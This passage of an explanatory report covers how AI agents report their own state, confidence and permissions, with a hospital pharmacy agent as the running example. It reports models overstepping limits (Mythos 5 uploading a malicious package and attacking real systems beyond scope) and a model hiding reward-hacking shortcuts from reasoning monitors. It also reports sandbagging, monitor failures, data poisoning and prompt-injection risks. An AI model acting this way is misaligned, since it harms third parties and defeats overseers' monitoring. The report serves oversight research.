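A peer's observation shouldn't replace the agent's health report, because a timeout may come from the peer's own connection. If the record shows both reports, an observer can see the disagreement and look for the cause. Gosmar and colleagues leave open whether several independent peers that agree should be able to change the health state. The peers' agreement would be weak evidence if they all used the same faulty network.

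Governance needs a ranking of sources because a compromised agent could otherwise lift its own quarantine. In one example, a monitoring agent suspects that another agent has followed malicious instructions hidden in its input, and sets that agent to `under-review`. A coordinator acting for the operator compares the alert with other evidence, then quarantines the agent, reduces its permissions or returns it to normal. This keeps one detector's mistake from becoming a lasting restriction. But the rules let a source clear a state set by another source of equal rank, so one guardrail could undo another's quarantine.

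The agent may report a restriction on itself, but it can't remove one that a higher source has set. Yang proposes a similar rule for permissions. Changes that reduce an agent's authority may take effect at once, but changes that expand it need the owner's approval. The freshness rule suggested earlier, for ending a stock count's validity early, has the same form. These rules make mistakes safer, but a false alarm can still take a working pharmacy agent out of service.

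A higher-ranked source doesn't always have better information. Only the agent can determine how much more work it can accept, so ASP leaves reporting `idle`, `busy` and `at-capacity` to the agent. An adapter reporting for an agent that doesn't support ASP should leave empty any dimension it can't observe. For instance, an adapter with access only to a conversation can report who has the floor but not why that agent is silent.

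Messages can arrive out of order. If `degraded` reaches the server before a delayed `healthy` message, the older state could replace the newer one. Each sender therefore numbers its messages about an agent. The server adds a late message with a lower number to the history but doesn't use it to update the current state.

### MARC's record of a decision

A MARC record applies to one decision point. A controller, which may be part of the model or separate software, decides what the system should do next and issues the record:

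1. It estimates whether the system can handle the request reliably with the resources it has. This is `pre_capability`.
2. It scores five sources of uncertainty from 0 to 1: an ambiguous request, missing or stale evidence, a limit on the system's ability, conflicting evidence, and safety.
3. It identifies the best available remedy and chooses one of seven actions: answer, clarify, retrieve, use a tool, deliberate, abstain or escalate to a person.
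4. It states what the confidence band (low, medium or high) refers to.
5. If there is an answer, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right.

After retrieving evidence, using a tool or deliberating, the system makes a new assessment. The other four actions end the process. The five scores need not add up to 1, because a request can be ambiguous and also lack evidence. Safety is on the list for convenience, although it usually represents a limit on what the system may do rather than doubt about the facts.

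The draft's main JSON example shows a system that has received an ambiguous request:

| Field | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| `pre_capability` | 0.41 | The system is unlikely to handle the request reliably as it stands |
| `uncertainty` | 0.78 for ambiguity, 0.22 for missing evidence, less for the rest | The main problem is the wording of the request |
| `primary_source` | `ambiguity` | This source drives the choice of action |
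| `remediability` | `user_clarification` | The user can resolve the problem |
| `selected_action` | `CLARIFY` | The system asks a question instead of answering |
| `post_answer_confidence` | `null` | There is no answer to rate yet |
| `confidence_band` | `low` | See the next field |
| `confidence_target` | `direct_answer_suitability` | A direct answer would be unsuitable at this point |
| `recommended_next_step` | Ask one clarifying question | A short instruction for the receiver |

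The pharmacy agent might issue much the same record for the earlier question about amoxicillin, which the pharmacy stocks as capsules and as a liquid. Without `confidence_target`, a receiver could mistake "low" for doubt about whether the agent was right to ask the nurse. c4tz added the field only in the May version, after recognising this ambiguity.

If the nurse replies "capsules" and the agent answers, the record must include `post_answer_confidence`, and the target must be `answer`. The draft defines this figure as the likelihood that the answer is "correct or acceptable for its intended use". Correctness and acceptability can be different targets, as they were when the agent had to guess which form the nurse meant, so a hospital using MARC would need to choose one.

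`pre_capability` has a similar problem. It corresponds roughly to the in-advance confidence that Barkan and colleagues distinguished from confidence in a finished answer, and MARC rightly requires separate fields for the two. But the draft lets each developer decide how to calculate `pre_capability` and doesn't define what counts as success. Until a developer defines success, nobody can test the figure with a Brier score.

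Like the confidence factors described earlier, MARC's sources of uncertainty call for different remedies. Two of the draft's examples have similar `pre_capability` scores, 0.44 and 0.39, but the first system asks the user a question because the request is ambiguous, while the second searches for sources because evidence is missing. Sharma and Shah treat confidence as a control signal that leads to actions such as proceeding, retrying, escalating or stopping. This signal can draw on both the clarity of the request and the freshness of the data, whereas MARC scores them separately.

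The draft doesn't allow "none" as the main source of uncertainty. In another example, a system answers with a confidence of 0.79, labeled "high", but still has to name missing evidence as its main source of uncertainty, even though that source scores only 0.12. MARC also defines a shorter record for users that normally leaves out the scores, so a user would see "high" beside "missing evidence" and could not tell how minor the shortage was.

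### Why "high" may not mean the same thing elsewhere

Each deployment sets its own boundaries for low, medium and high, and must document them to claim that it follows MARC. c4tz warns receivers not to assume that another deployment's "high" means the same as their own.

Suppose the pharmacy labels an answer "high" when its confidence is at least 0.75, but the ward's program was written for a supplier whose "high" band starts at 0.95. If the confidence figures are calibrated, that supplier's "high" answers are wrong at most 5% of the time, while the pharmacy's could be wrong up to 25% of the time. Using the same boundaries would not fully solve the problem, because a small model's answers might carry a confidence of 0.95 but be right only 60% of the time. The optional `calibration_profile` field names the method a deployment used to turn its estimates into bands, but the receiver still needs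 the documentation for that method.

How far to rely on a record also depends on where it came from. The draft describes four trust contexts:

- **Local:** the same organisation issues and uses the record.
- **Delegated:** a component issues it under the receiver's own operating rules.
- **Cross-domain:** it comes from another organisation.
- **Attested:** a security mechanism ties it to an authenticated issuer or a particular request.

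These categories overlap, since a record from a supplier can be both cross-domain and attested. A MARC record has no field for its trust context, so the receiver has to infer it from how the record arrived.

MARC leaves security to whatever protocol carries the record. That protocol should guard against replay, in which someone resends a genuine old record. A receiver with only the record could not tell from any date in it that a "high" was from yesterday.

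### What each format leaves out

MARC's full record has 16 fields, nine of them mandatory, but none gives a time or identifies the component that issued the record. The table compares the formats on what a self-state record needs to cover.

| | ASP | MARC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in an answer | No field | A number, a band and a target |
| Data freshness | No field for the age of information, though the server marks an unreachable agent's last task as stale | No dates, though stale information can raise the score for missing evidence |
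| Safety mode | States under governance, health and task | A safety score and actions such as abstaining, but no field for continuing restrictions or a substitute model |
| Time of issue | A timestamp in every message | No field |
| Author of each field | One source for each message, with a credential that the server checks | No field |

Both formats allow additions. The sample schema for MARC, which software can use to check a record's structure, rejects an unknown field unless its name starts with `x_`. The pharmacy could add `x_issued_at`, but other receivers would probably ignore it. ASP puts custom fields in an object called `ext`, which the server must pass on. A shortened message that combined the two might look like this:

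```json
{
  "agentId": "urn:agent:example:pharmacy-stock",
  "source": "self",
  "ts": "2026-12-05T10:05:00Z",
  "ext": {
    "org.example.pharmacy": {
      "answer_id": "stock-4502",
      "post_answer_confidence": 0.90,
      "confidence_target": "answer",
      "counted_at": "2026-12-05T09:00:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

This message has a confidence figure, a time of issue and the time of the stock count. But `source` covers the whole message, so it attributes the count time to the agent even though the database supplied it. ASP avoids this for its own states by having each component send separate messages. A record that combines entries from several components needs to name the author of each field, as the `written_by` entries do in the first pharmacy record.

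Combining the formats also creates a privacy problem. ASP keeps the content of requests off the status server, but a MARC record can reveal it. In one of c4tz's examples, the recommended next step is to ask for a jurisdiction and tax year, which shows what the user wanted to know. The draft advises treating records with such signals as at least as sensitive as the request.

The pharmacy could avoid both problems by keeping two linked records. One would be attached to each reply and give its confidence and count time, which the nurse needs when reading it. The other would stay on the status server and hold the agent's health and permissions, which can change between replies. The scheduling program would check both records before making a reservation.

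### Agent Cards, task states and tool annotations

The protocols that agents use to communicate already include some of this information. For example, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents delegate tasks to each other, has Agent Cards that give an agent's name, version and skills. Like a system card, an Agent Card is fixed, so it can't show that the agent is currently overloaded.

Nine of ASP's 14 states, including `working`, `input-required` and `failed`, come unchanged from A2A's task states. ASP adds the other five, such as `awaiting-approval` and `timed-out`. According to Gosmar and colleagues, A2A shows a task's state only to the client that requested the task. If the ward's program had asked the pharmacy agent to reserve capsules, the task's state would have shown it that the work was in progress, but not that an operator had just quarantined the agent. Other programs could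 not have seen the task at all.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources. In its 2025 version, a provider can annotate a tool with hints, such as "read-only", and can state when a document last changed. The hints describe the tool, so they stay the same when an agent loses permission to use it. The modification time is closer to a freshness field, but it applies to the document, not to the facts in it.

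The metadata of either protocol could carry MARC records. A program would then receive each record together with the response it describes, as it does with the fields in Claude's API that report a fallback.

### Fixed documentation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act relies heavily on documents that describe a system in general. A company that supplies a high-risk AI system must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market, keep that documentation up to date, and provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. The Act also requires record-keeping and human oversight while the system is in use. Gosmar and colleagues suggest that a history of ASP states could serve as evidence of what each agent was doing and who intervened.

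The Act originally applied most of its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A supplier therefore needs to check which date applies to its system. This documentation is fixed, like an Agent Card, so it can't show which model answered a given request.

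### A record for the agent itself

A person or another program usually reads the record in ASP and MARC. In *Springdrift*, the agent itself reads the record in its prompt and can't overwrite the values.

The record's confidence value is a score out of 100 that measures how familiar the agent's current work is. Up to 40 points come from whether the agent's memory contains similar past cases, up to 40 from its recent success rate, and up to 20 from the share of its tool calls that worked. For example, an agent with similar cases in memory, a recent success rate of 80% and a tool success rate of 90% would score 40 + 32 + 18 = 90. The agent would get this score before it started writing its answer, so a reader should not treat it as a 90% chance that the answer is right.

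Other scores track repeated failures. One, which the developer labels "desperation", rises when the system retries failed tools or rejects the agent's output. On 5 April 2026, a bug caused the check on outgoing messages to reject every reply, and this score went from 0% to 80% within two cycles. The operator found and fixed the bug. The agent had also described the problem in its log. *Springdrift* covers only one agent with one operator, so the episode doesn't show how much the scores help in general.

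An earlier design let these scores adjust the thresholds of the safety checks. The developer removed that link because repeated failure can lead an agent to take shortcuts, which is when strict checks matter most. If a higher score had loosened the checks, an agent could have weakened its own restrictions by failing often enough. In the current version, the agent may respond to a high score by narrowing the task, pausing to diagnose the problem or asking the operator for help, but it can't change the thresholds.

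The software calculates the scores from visible events such as failed tool calls and rejected replies. If the agent takes a shortcut that triggers none of these, the record will look normal.

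## When a system's report about itself is false

A record that looks normal can still be false, and the nurse reading it can't tell why. The cause of the error determines which outside check would reveal it.

| Cause | Pharmacy example | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not know | The model states 0.90 for answers that are right 60% of the time | Comparing many answers with the shelf |
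| Someone told the system something wrong | A settings file lists the agent as read-only, but its database account can place orders | Trying to place a test order |
| Training taught the model to misreport | The model skips the database query and leaves that out of its report | Comparing the report with the log of tool calls |
| An attacker controls the source | Altered host software writes `read_only` whatever the agent can do | Attestation of the host software |

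A provider can also build a system to misreport its own state. If Fable 5's hidden safeguard had come with a mode field, Anthropic would have had to make that field report falsely to keep the safeguard hidden. ASP's ranking of sources determines which report prevails, but it doesn't establish whether that report is true.

### When the system does not know

A miscalibrated model reports inaccurate confidence because it has no better figure or has never learned to report one, not because it is concealing one. Miscalibration can be detected only across many replies.

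Out of 100 replies marked 0.90, a calibrated agent should get about 90 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. A score from 84 to 96 would be unremarkable, while 75 would be strong evidence that the stated confidence is too high. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If twenty replies were wrong because they relied on the same faulty stock count, the pharmacy has found only one mistake.

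### When someone tells the system something wrong

Anthropic found four incidents of this kind in its own cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional company's computers. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

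Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

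The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from that run, without the surrounding history, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The comparison is slightly unfair because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model often ignored it. But in 72% of its actions, the original model described the output as part of the simulation.

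Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model about its situation. These answers are a warning for anyone who wants to fill a field by asking:

- At one point, the model put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead in that case, it cut the figure to 1–2% or less and called the first answer a "lazy hedge".
- Across the cases in which the model admitted some chance of real harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time when challenged. It stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.
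- It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that no operator would read.

The false statement about internet access was easy to check from outside. A program inside the environment could have tried to reach a public address before the test, and the network could have logged outgoing connections during it. Anthropic eventually found the incidents by searching its stored transcripts for signs of internet access. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident.

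An outside check can fail if it relies on the model's own account. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, one type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. If the pharmacy used a second model to check the agent, the second model would need to see the database's response as well as the agent's description of it.

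### When the record is true and the conduct is still wrong

Correcting a false field may not change what the system does. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. The model mentioned that they might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45%, much as before.

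A plain statement worked better. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued along its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less success with plain statements. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI's case began differently, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute found out through outside observation rather than a self-report, when its security team noticed unusual data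 transfers leaving its research systems.

AISI (2026) later replayed the scenario in simulation. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The report also found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

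The two sets of experiments used different scenarios and wordings, so it isn't clear why a plain statement stopped the original attack in one set but not in the other. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

Part of the problem is that whether a target is real and whether the system is permitted to attack it are separate fields. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model did so much less often.

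The position of a statement also matters. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A host should therefore repeat a restriction just before each action. The host should also enforce the restriction itself. In the pharmacy, `read_only` has to be a limit on the database account, so that an order fails even if the model ignores the field.

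### When training rewards a false report

A model may have accurate information about what it did and still leave it out of its report. In October 2026, Google described how training can cause this. During reinforcement learning, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning.

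*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it was probably growing. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number left out of the reasoning roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). The reasoning still included nearly two thirds of the shortcuts at the end, so reading it remained useful, but less so than before.

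This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. The best evidence that the penalty caused the change is that mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

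Training penalised certain words, so the model used fewer of them, though it may not have intended to hide anything. The same could happen with a self-state record. If the pharmacy's supplier penalised the agent for writing "I did not check the database", the agent might stop writing the sentence without checking any more often. This would be detectable from the log of tool calls, provided that the agent can't edit the log.

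### Rewarding the report only for honesty

Google's accident tied the model's account of its work to its score for the work. OpenAI has tried to separate the two. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that the company trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
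2. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness.
4. That score affects only the confession. Admitting a violation can't lower the reward for the answer.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts differ, which misleads a judge that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reports that it didn't meet the requirement.

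OpenAI trained a model using a weak judge to grade both its answers and its confessions, in which it reported its own failures. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers because the model was learning to fool it. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model didn't learn to fool the judge in its confessions as well. Suppose a coding model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them has the higher expected reward. A false confession might also get past its judge 50% of the time. But an honest one is easy to write, since the model can show exactly how it tricked the tests, and easy to verify. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time, confessing honestly has the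 higher expected reward.

This argument is strongest when the model can point to a specific fault. A confession that reports no faults is much harder to verify, because the judge would have to search the whole answer for one. A model that could predict what the judge would miss might learn to admit small faults and omit large ones. The experiments so far don't rule this out for more capable models.

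OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model broke its instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Training for honesty can reduce deliberate omissions, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks. For example, an agent that misread "amoxicillin" as "ampicillin" would honestly report that it had looked up the right drug.

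In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because those confessions were already mostly accurate. But when it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to name the goal it had failed to meet, instead of saying it was unsure.

Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the limit. Whether that counts as honest depends on whether the reader needs to know the motive.

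Barak and colleagues also gave a monitor the confessions, the model's written reasoning, or both. Many of these tests measured whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many of them, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Written reasoning can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about, while a confession is more likely to cover only what the request asks. But confessions work even when the model writes no reasoning.

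A confession would be most useful to the pharmacy for steps that the log doesn't include, such as the agent guessing what an abbreviation in the nurse's message meant. The log does record whether the agent queried the database.

### When an attacker controls the source

An attacker can corrupt a record at several points. Poisoned training data can make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Research by AISI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. Instructions hidden in a document can lead an otherwise sound model to write a false entry. An intruder can also replace the host software or alter the message on its way to the ward.

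A system can't be relied on to report that it is compromised, because the attacker may control its answer. An ordinary digital signature reveals changes made in transit, but an attacker who has taken over the host can use the host's signing key to sign false reports. The receiver needs evidence from a part of the machine that the attacker can't reach.

The IETF described a general design for this in RFC 9334, published in 2023. RFC 9711, from 2025, defines a message format for it, the Entity Attestation Token. Neither document is specific to AI. In the pharmacy, the server that runs the agent host would be the attester, the ward's scheduling program would be the relying party, and a separate service, the verifier, would judge the evidence:

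1. When the server starts, a protected component, often a security chip, records a hash of the host software and its settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Later, the ward's program wants to rely on the server. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The protected component puts the fingerprints and the nonce in a message and signs it with a private key that the host software can't read. This message is the evidence.
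4. The verifier checks the signature, using the chip maker's assurance that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the fingerprints with approved values from the software's supplier.
5. The verifier signs its conclusion and sends it to the ward's program, which decides whether to rely on the server.

The evidence consists of claims. A claim is a piece of information that someone asserts, usually a name and a value. A shortened token might contain these:

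```json
{
  "eat_nonce": "Zx81k0QmT4uB7vLr",
  "iat": 1796465100,
  "swname": "pharmacy-agent-host",
  "swversion": ["4.2.1"],
  "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot",
  "uptime": 187200
}
```

`iat` gives the time of issue, 10:05 on 5 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. The server has been running for 52 hours, and its debugging tools, which could alter a running program, have been disabled the whole time. The fingerprints would go in another claim, `measurements`.

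The nonce proves that the signature is recent, even if the two machines' clocks disagree. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the chip must have signed the message after the verifier sent the nonce. If the verifier sends the nonce at 10:05:00 and gets the reply at 10:05:02, the signature is at most two seconds old. An attacker who saved a good message yesterday can't use it again, because it contains the wrong nonce. A protocol that carries MARC's "attested" records could use a nonce the same way.

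A message with a recent signature can contain older data. RFC 9711 notes that a device may hold some data, such as measurements from start-up, for days before it signs a token. In the pharmacy's token, the signature is seconds old but the fingerprints are 52 hours old. If an intruder changed the program in memory after start-up, the fingerprints might stay the same.

### What attestation can prove about each field

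Attestation is most useful for the safety mode, because the mode depends largely on software and settings. Attestation can show that the server loaded the approved version of the host with the read-only settings. It would also reveal an altered host that always wrote `read_only`, since its fingerprint wouldn't match the approved version's.

Attestation can't show that the approved settings are the right ones. If the supplier approved a configuration that left ordering switched on, the system would pass every check. Attestation would have exposed the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests only if the fingerprints covered the network settings and someone had approved a version with the connection closed. A poisoned model would also pass if the supplier took the approved fingerprint after the poisoning. If the model runs on a provider's machines, the hospital can attest its own server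 but needs the provider's cooperation to attest the rest.

For data freshness, attestation can show that approved database software supplied the count time and that nobody changed it afterwards. RFC 9711 lets a token contain separately signed tokens from different parts of a system, so the database could sign the count time and the host could sign the mode. But no signature can show that the technician counted correctly at 09:00 or that the boxes are still there.

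Signing does the least for reports of confidence. A signature can prove that model-b produced the figure 0.90 with approved software and that nobody altered it, but a badly calibrated model's figure would get the same signature. The poor calibration could be detected only from a record of outcomes.

Attestation can make that record more useful, though. If the fingerprints cover the model and prompt as well as the host software, the ward's program can check whether a new 0.90 comes from the combination the pharmacy tested, and treat the figure as untested if it doesn't.

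## What people and other agents do with the record

Suppose the pharmacy has checked enough of its agent's replies against the shelves to know how often the agent is right when it reports a confidence of 0.90. The nurse still has to decide whether to send a porter at once or ring the pharmacy first, which depends on the time and effort a call takes and the harm a mistake could do.

### When to act without checking

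Let p be the probability that the reply is right, c the cost of checking it, and L the cost of acting on a wrong reply. If a check always catches an error, checking costs c every time. Acting without a check costs L whenever the reply is wrong, or (1 − p)L on average. Acting unchecked is therefore cheaper when:

(1 − p)L < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/L

If a call takes two minutes and acting on a wrong reply wastes 50 minutes of the ward's time, acting without a call saves time on average only when the reply's probability of being correct is above 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. The nurse should therefore ring about a reply marked 0.90. But if that reply's true probability of being correct is 0.97, acting at once wastes 1.5 minutes on average, slightly less than the call takes.

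If the agent states 0.97 but is right only 90% of the time, a nurse who follows the rule never rings and loses an average of 0.10 × 50 = 5 minutes per reply instead of 2. If the agent states 0.90 but is right 99% of the time, the nurse spends two minutes on a call when acting at once would have lost half a minute on average. Understated confidence can waste at most the two minutes a call takes, while overstated confidence can waste up to 48 minutes per reply.

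A miscalibrated confidence figure does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of the receiver's threshold for checking answers. Agent C in the earlier example marked some answers 0.95 and others 0.75, although 90% of the first group and 40% of the second were right. A receiver that checks answers marked below 0.8 would check only the second group, just as it would if C's figures were accurate. With a threshold of 0.7, it would check neither group and would act on all 24 wrong answers in the second.

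Different readers need different thresholds. For someone planning next week's order, a wrong reply might waste only ten minutes, which gives a threshold of 0.80. If a patient needs the drug now and a mistake is as bad as losing 2,000 minutes, the threshold is 0.999 and the nurse should always ring. It is better for the record to give a probability and let each reader set the threshold.

The rule also assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only a share d of them, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(dL). When d is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.92, because a weaker check is worth making less often. If the technician who answers the phone just reads out the same morning count, the call catches almost none of the errors that an old count causes.

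### How people use a displayed figure

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how reliable an AI system is. They asked 272 people in the United States to use facts such as age, job and education to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 more for a bonus and learned after every case whether the judgement was right. Four of the five groups saw predictions from a conventional machine-learning program, which was right on 32 of the 40.

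| What participants saw | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 78.0% |
| The prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the AI's overall accuracy, and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Someone who always followed the program would have scored 80%. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The statement about overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone choose which predictions to override.

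The researchers had selected the program's eight errors so that four came with suitably low figures and four with misleadingly high ones. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who also saw a figure followed the wrong advice less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high. With a high figure, their odds of following the wrong advice were about 2.8 times those of the prediction-only group if they saw the program's confidence, and 1.9 times if they saw its accuracy on similar people.

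*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later article for doctors, recommends giving accuracy on similar past cases and describes this information as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results give little support for the second claim. People who saw the similar-case figure resisted confident errors slightly better than those who saw a confidence score, but the difference was not significant. Both groups did worse on these errors than people who saw neither figure. The group without AI joined the study separately, so the comparison with it was not fully random.

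Without a confidence figure, people have to judge an answer by how it reads, and they tend to trust it too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers with the models' ordinary explanations. The readers' calibration error was much larger, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

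Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of displaying confidence in *When Should I Trust This?*, a study of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw no indicator, and others saw source icons, a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same words in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

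The researchers put high- and low-confidence indicators on both correct and incorrect answers. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The confidence marking therefore affected perceived accuracy about as much as actual correctness did, and both effects were small. People initially trusted percentages least of all the indicators, but the differences between formats were small.

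Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Their trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and the differences between formats disappeared. A confident mistake reduced trust more than a hesitant correct answer did. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious figures may be preferable, which fits the consequences in the nurse's example. But the participants judged a screenshot and had nothing at stake, so the study is better evidence of their impressions than of what they would do on a ward.

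Interviews with eight users help explain the weak effects. Some read "85%" as the probability that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. The pharmacy's display should therefore state what the percentage refers to, as in "90% chance that the capsules are on the shelf". MARC's shorter record for users normally leaves out the scores, but the word "high" on its own is just as easy to misread.

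More detailed confidence displays can make matters worse by replacing the checks they were supposed to prompt. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often but didn't seem to help them detect errors. Marking the uncertainty of the relations within an answer made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the markings instead.

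### False precision and frequent warnings

Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed exact. But a pharmacy that has checked 100 replies marked 0.90 can't tell a true success rate of 0.90 from one of 0.87, because chance alone typically changes the number of successes by about three. Near the nurse's threshold of 0.96, the pharmacy would need almost 400 outcomes to reduce the standard error to one percentage point.

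Models' confidence figures can also be too coarse for the rule. A model that always rounds to a multiple of 0.05, as the chat models in the age-at-death test usually did, can't report a value between 0.95 and 1, so it would have to claim complete certainty to pass the nurse's threshold.

Warnings have a different problem, which is that people may start to ignore them. A calibrated reply just below the threshold is still right about 24 times out of 25, so a nurse who rings after every such warning will nearly always hear that the capsules are there. The calls are worth making on average, but the nurse may stop making them because each warning seems useless. Participants in Behzad and colleagues' study typically finished in about 15 minutes, and those in Warren and colleagues' study saw one screenshot, so neither study shows what people do after months of warnings. The crew of Air France 447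 didn't mention a stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds.

If the agent were better at telling its correct replies from its wrong ones, it could rate more of the correct ones above the threshold and so give fewer warnings. The pharmacy could also automate the check. If an electronic cabinet reports its contents, the ward's program can check every doubtful reply against the cabinet's records and alert the nurse only when they disagree.

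### Comparing figures from different agents

A program can apply the threshold rule every time, whereas a person may tire of it. It can also use reported confidence to choose which agent gets a question, defer the question to a person, or give some agents' votes more weight. Routing and weighted voting both require comparing confidence figures from different models, and the same figure may not mean the same thing for each model.

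Suppose model-a's stated confidence on stock questions is 0.95 but its answers are right 80% of the time, while model-b's stated confidence is 0.85 and its answers are right 90% of the time. A router that picks the model with the higher figure will always pick the worse one. The pharmacy first needs to recalibrate the figures by replacing each with the success rate that past outcomes support. Recalibrating need not change the order of one model's own figures, as the repair of agent C showed, but it can reverse the order between two models, which is the order the router uses.

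Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, recalibrate every model separately before combining their figures. They use this formula:

corrected confidence = σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + k)

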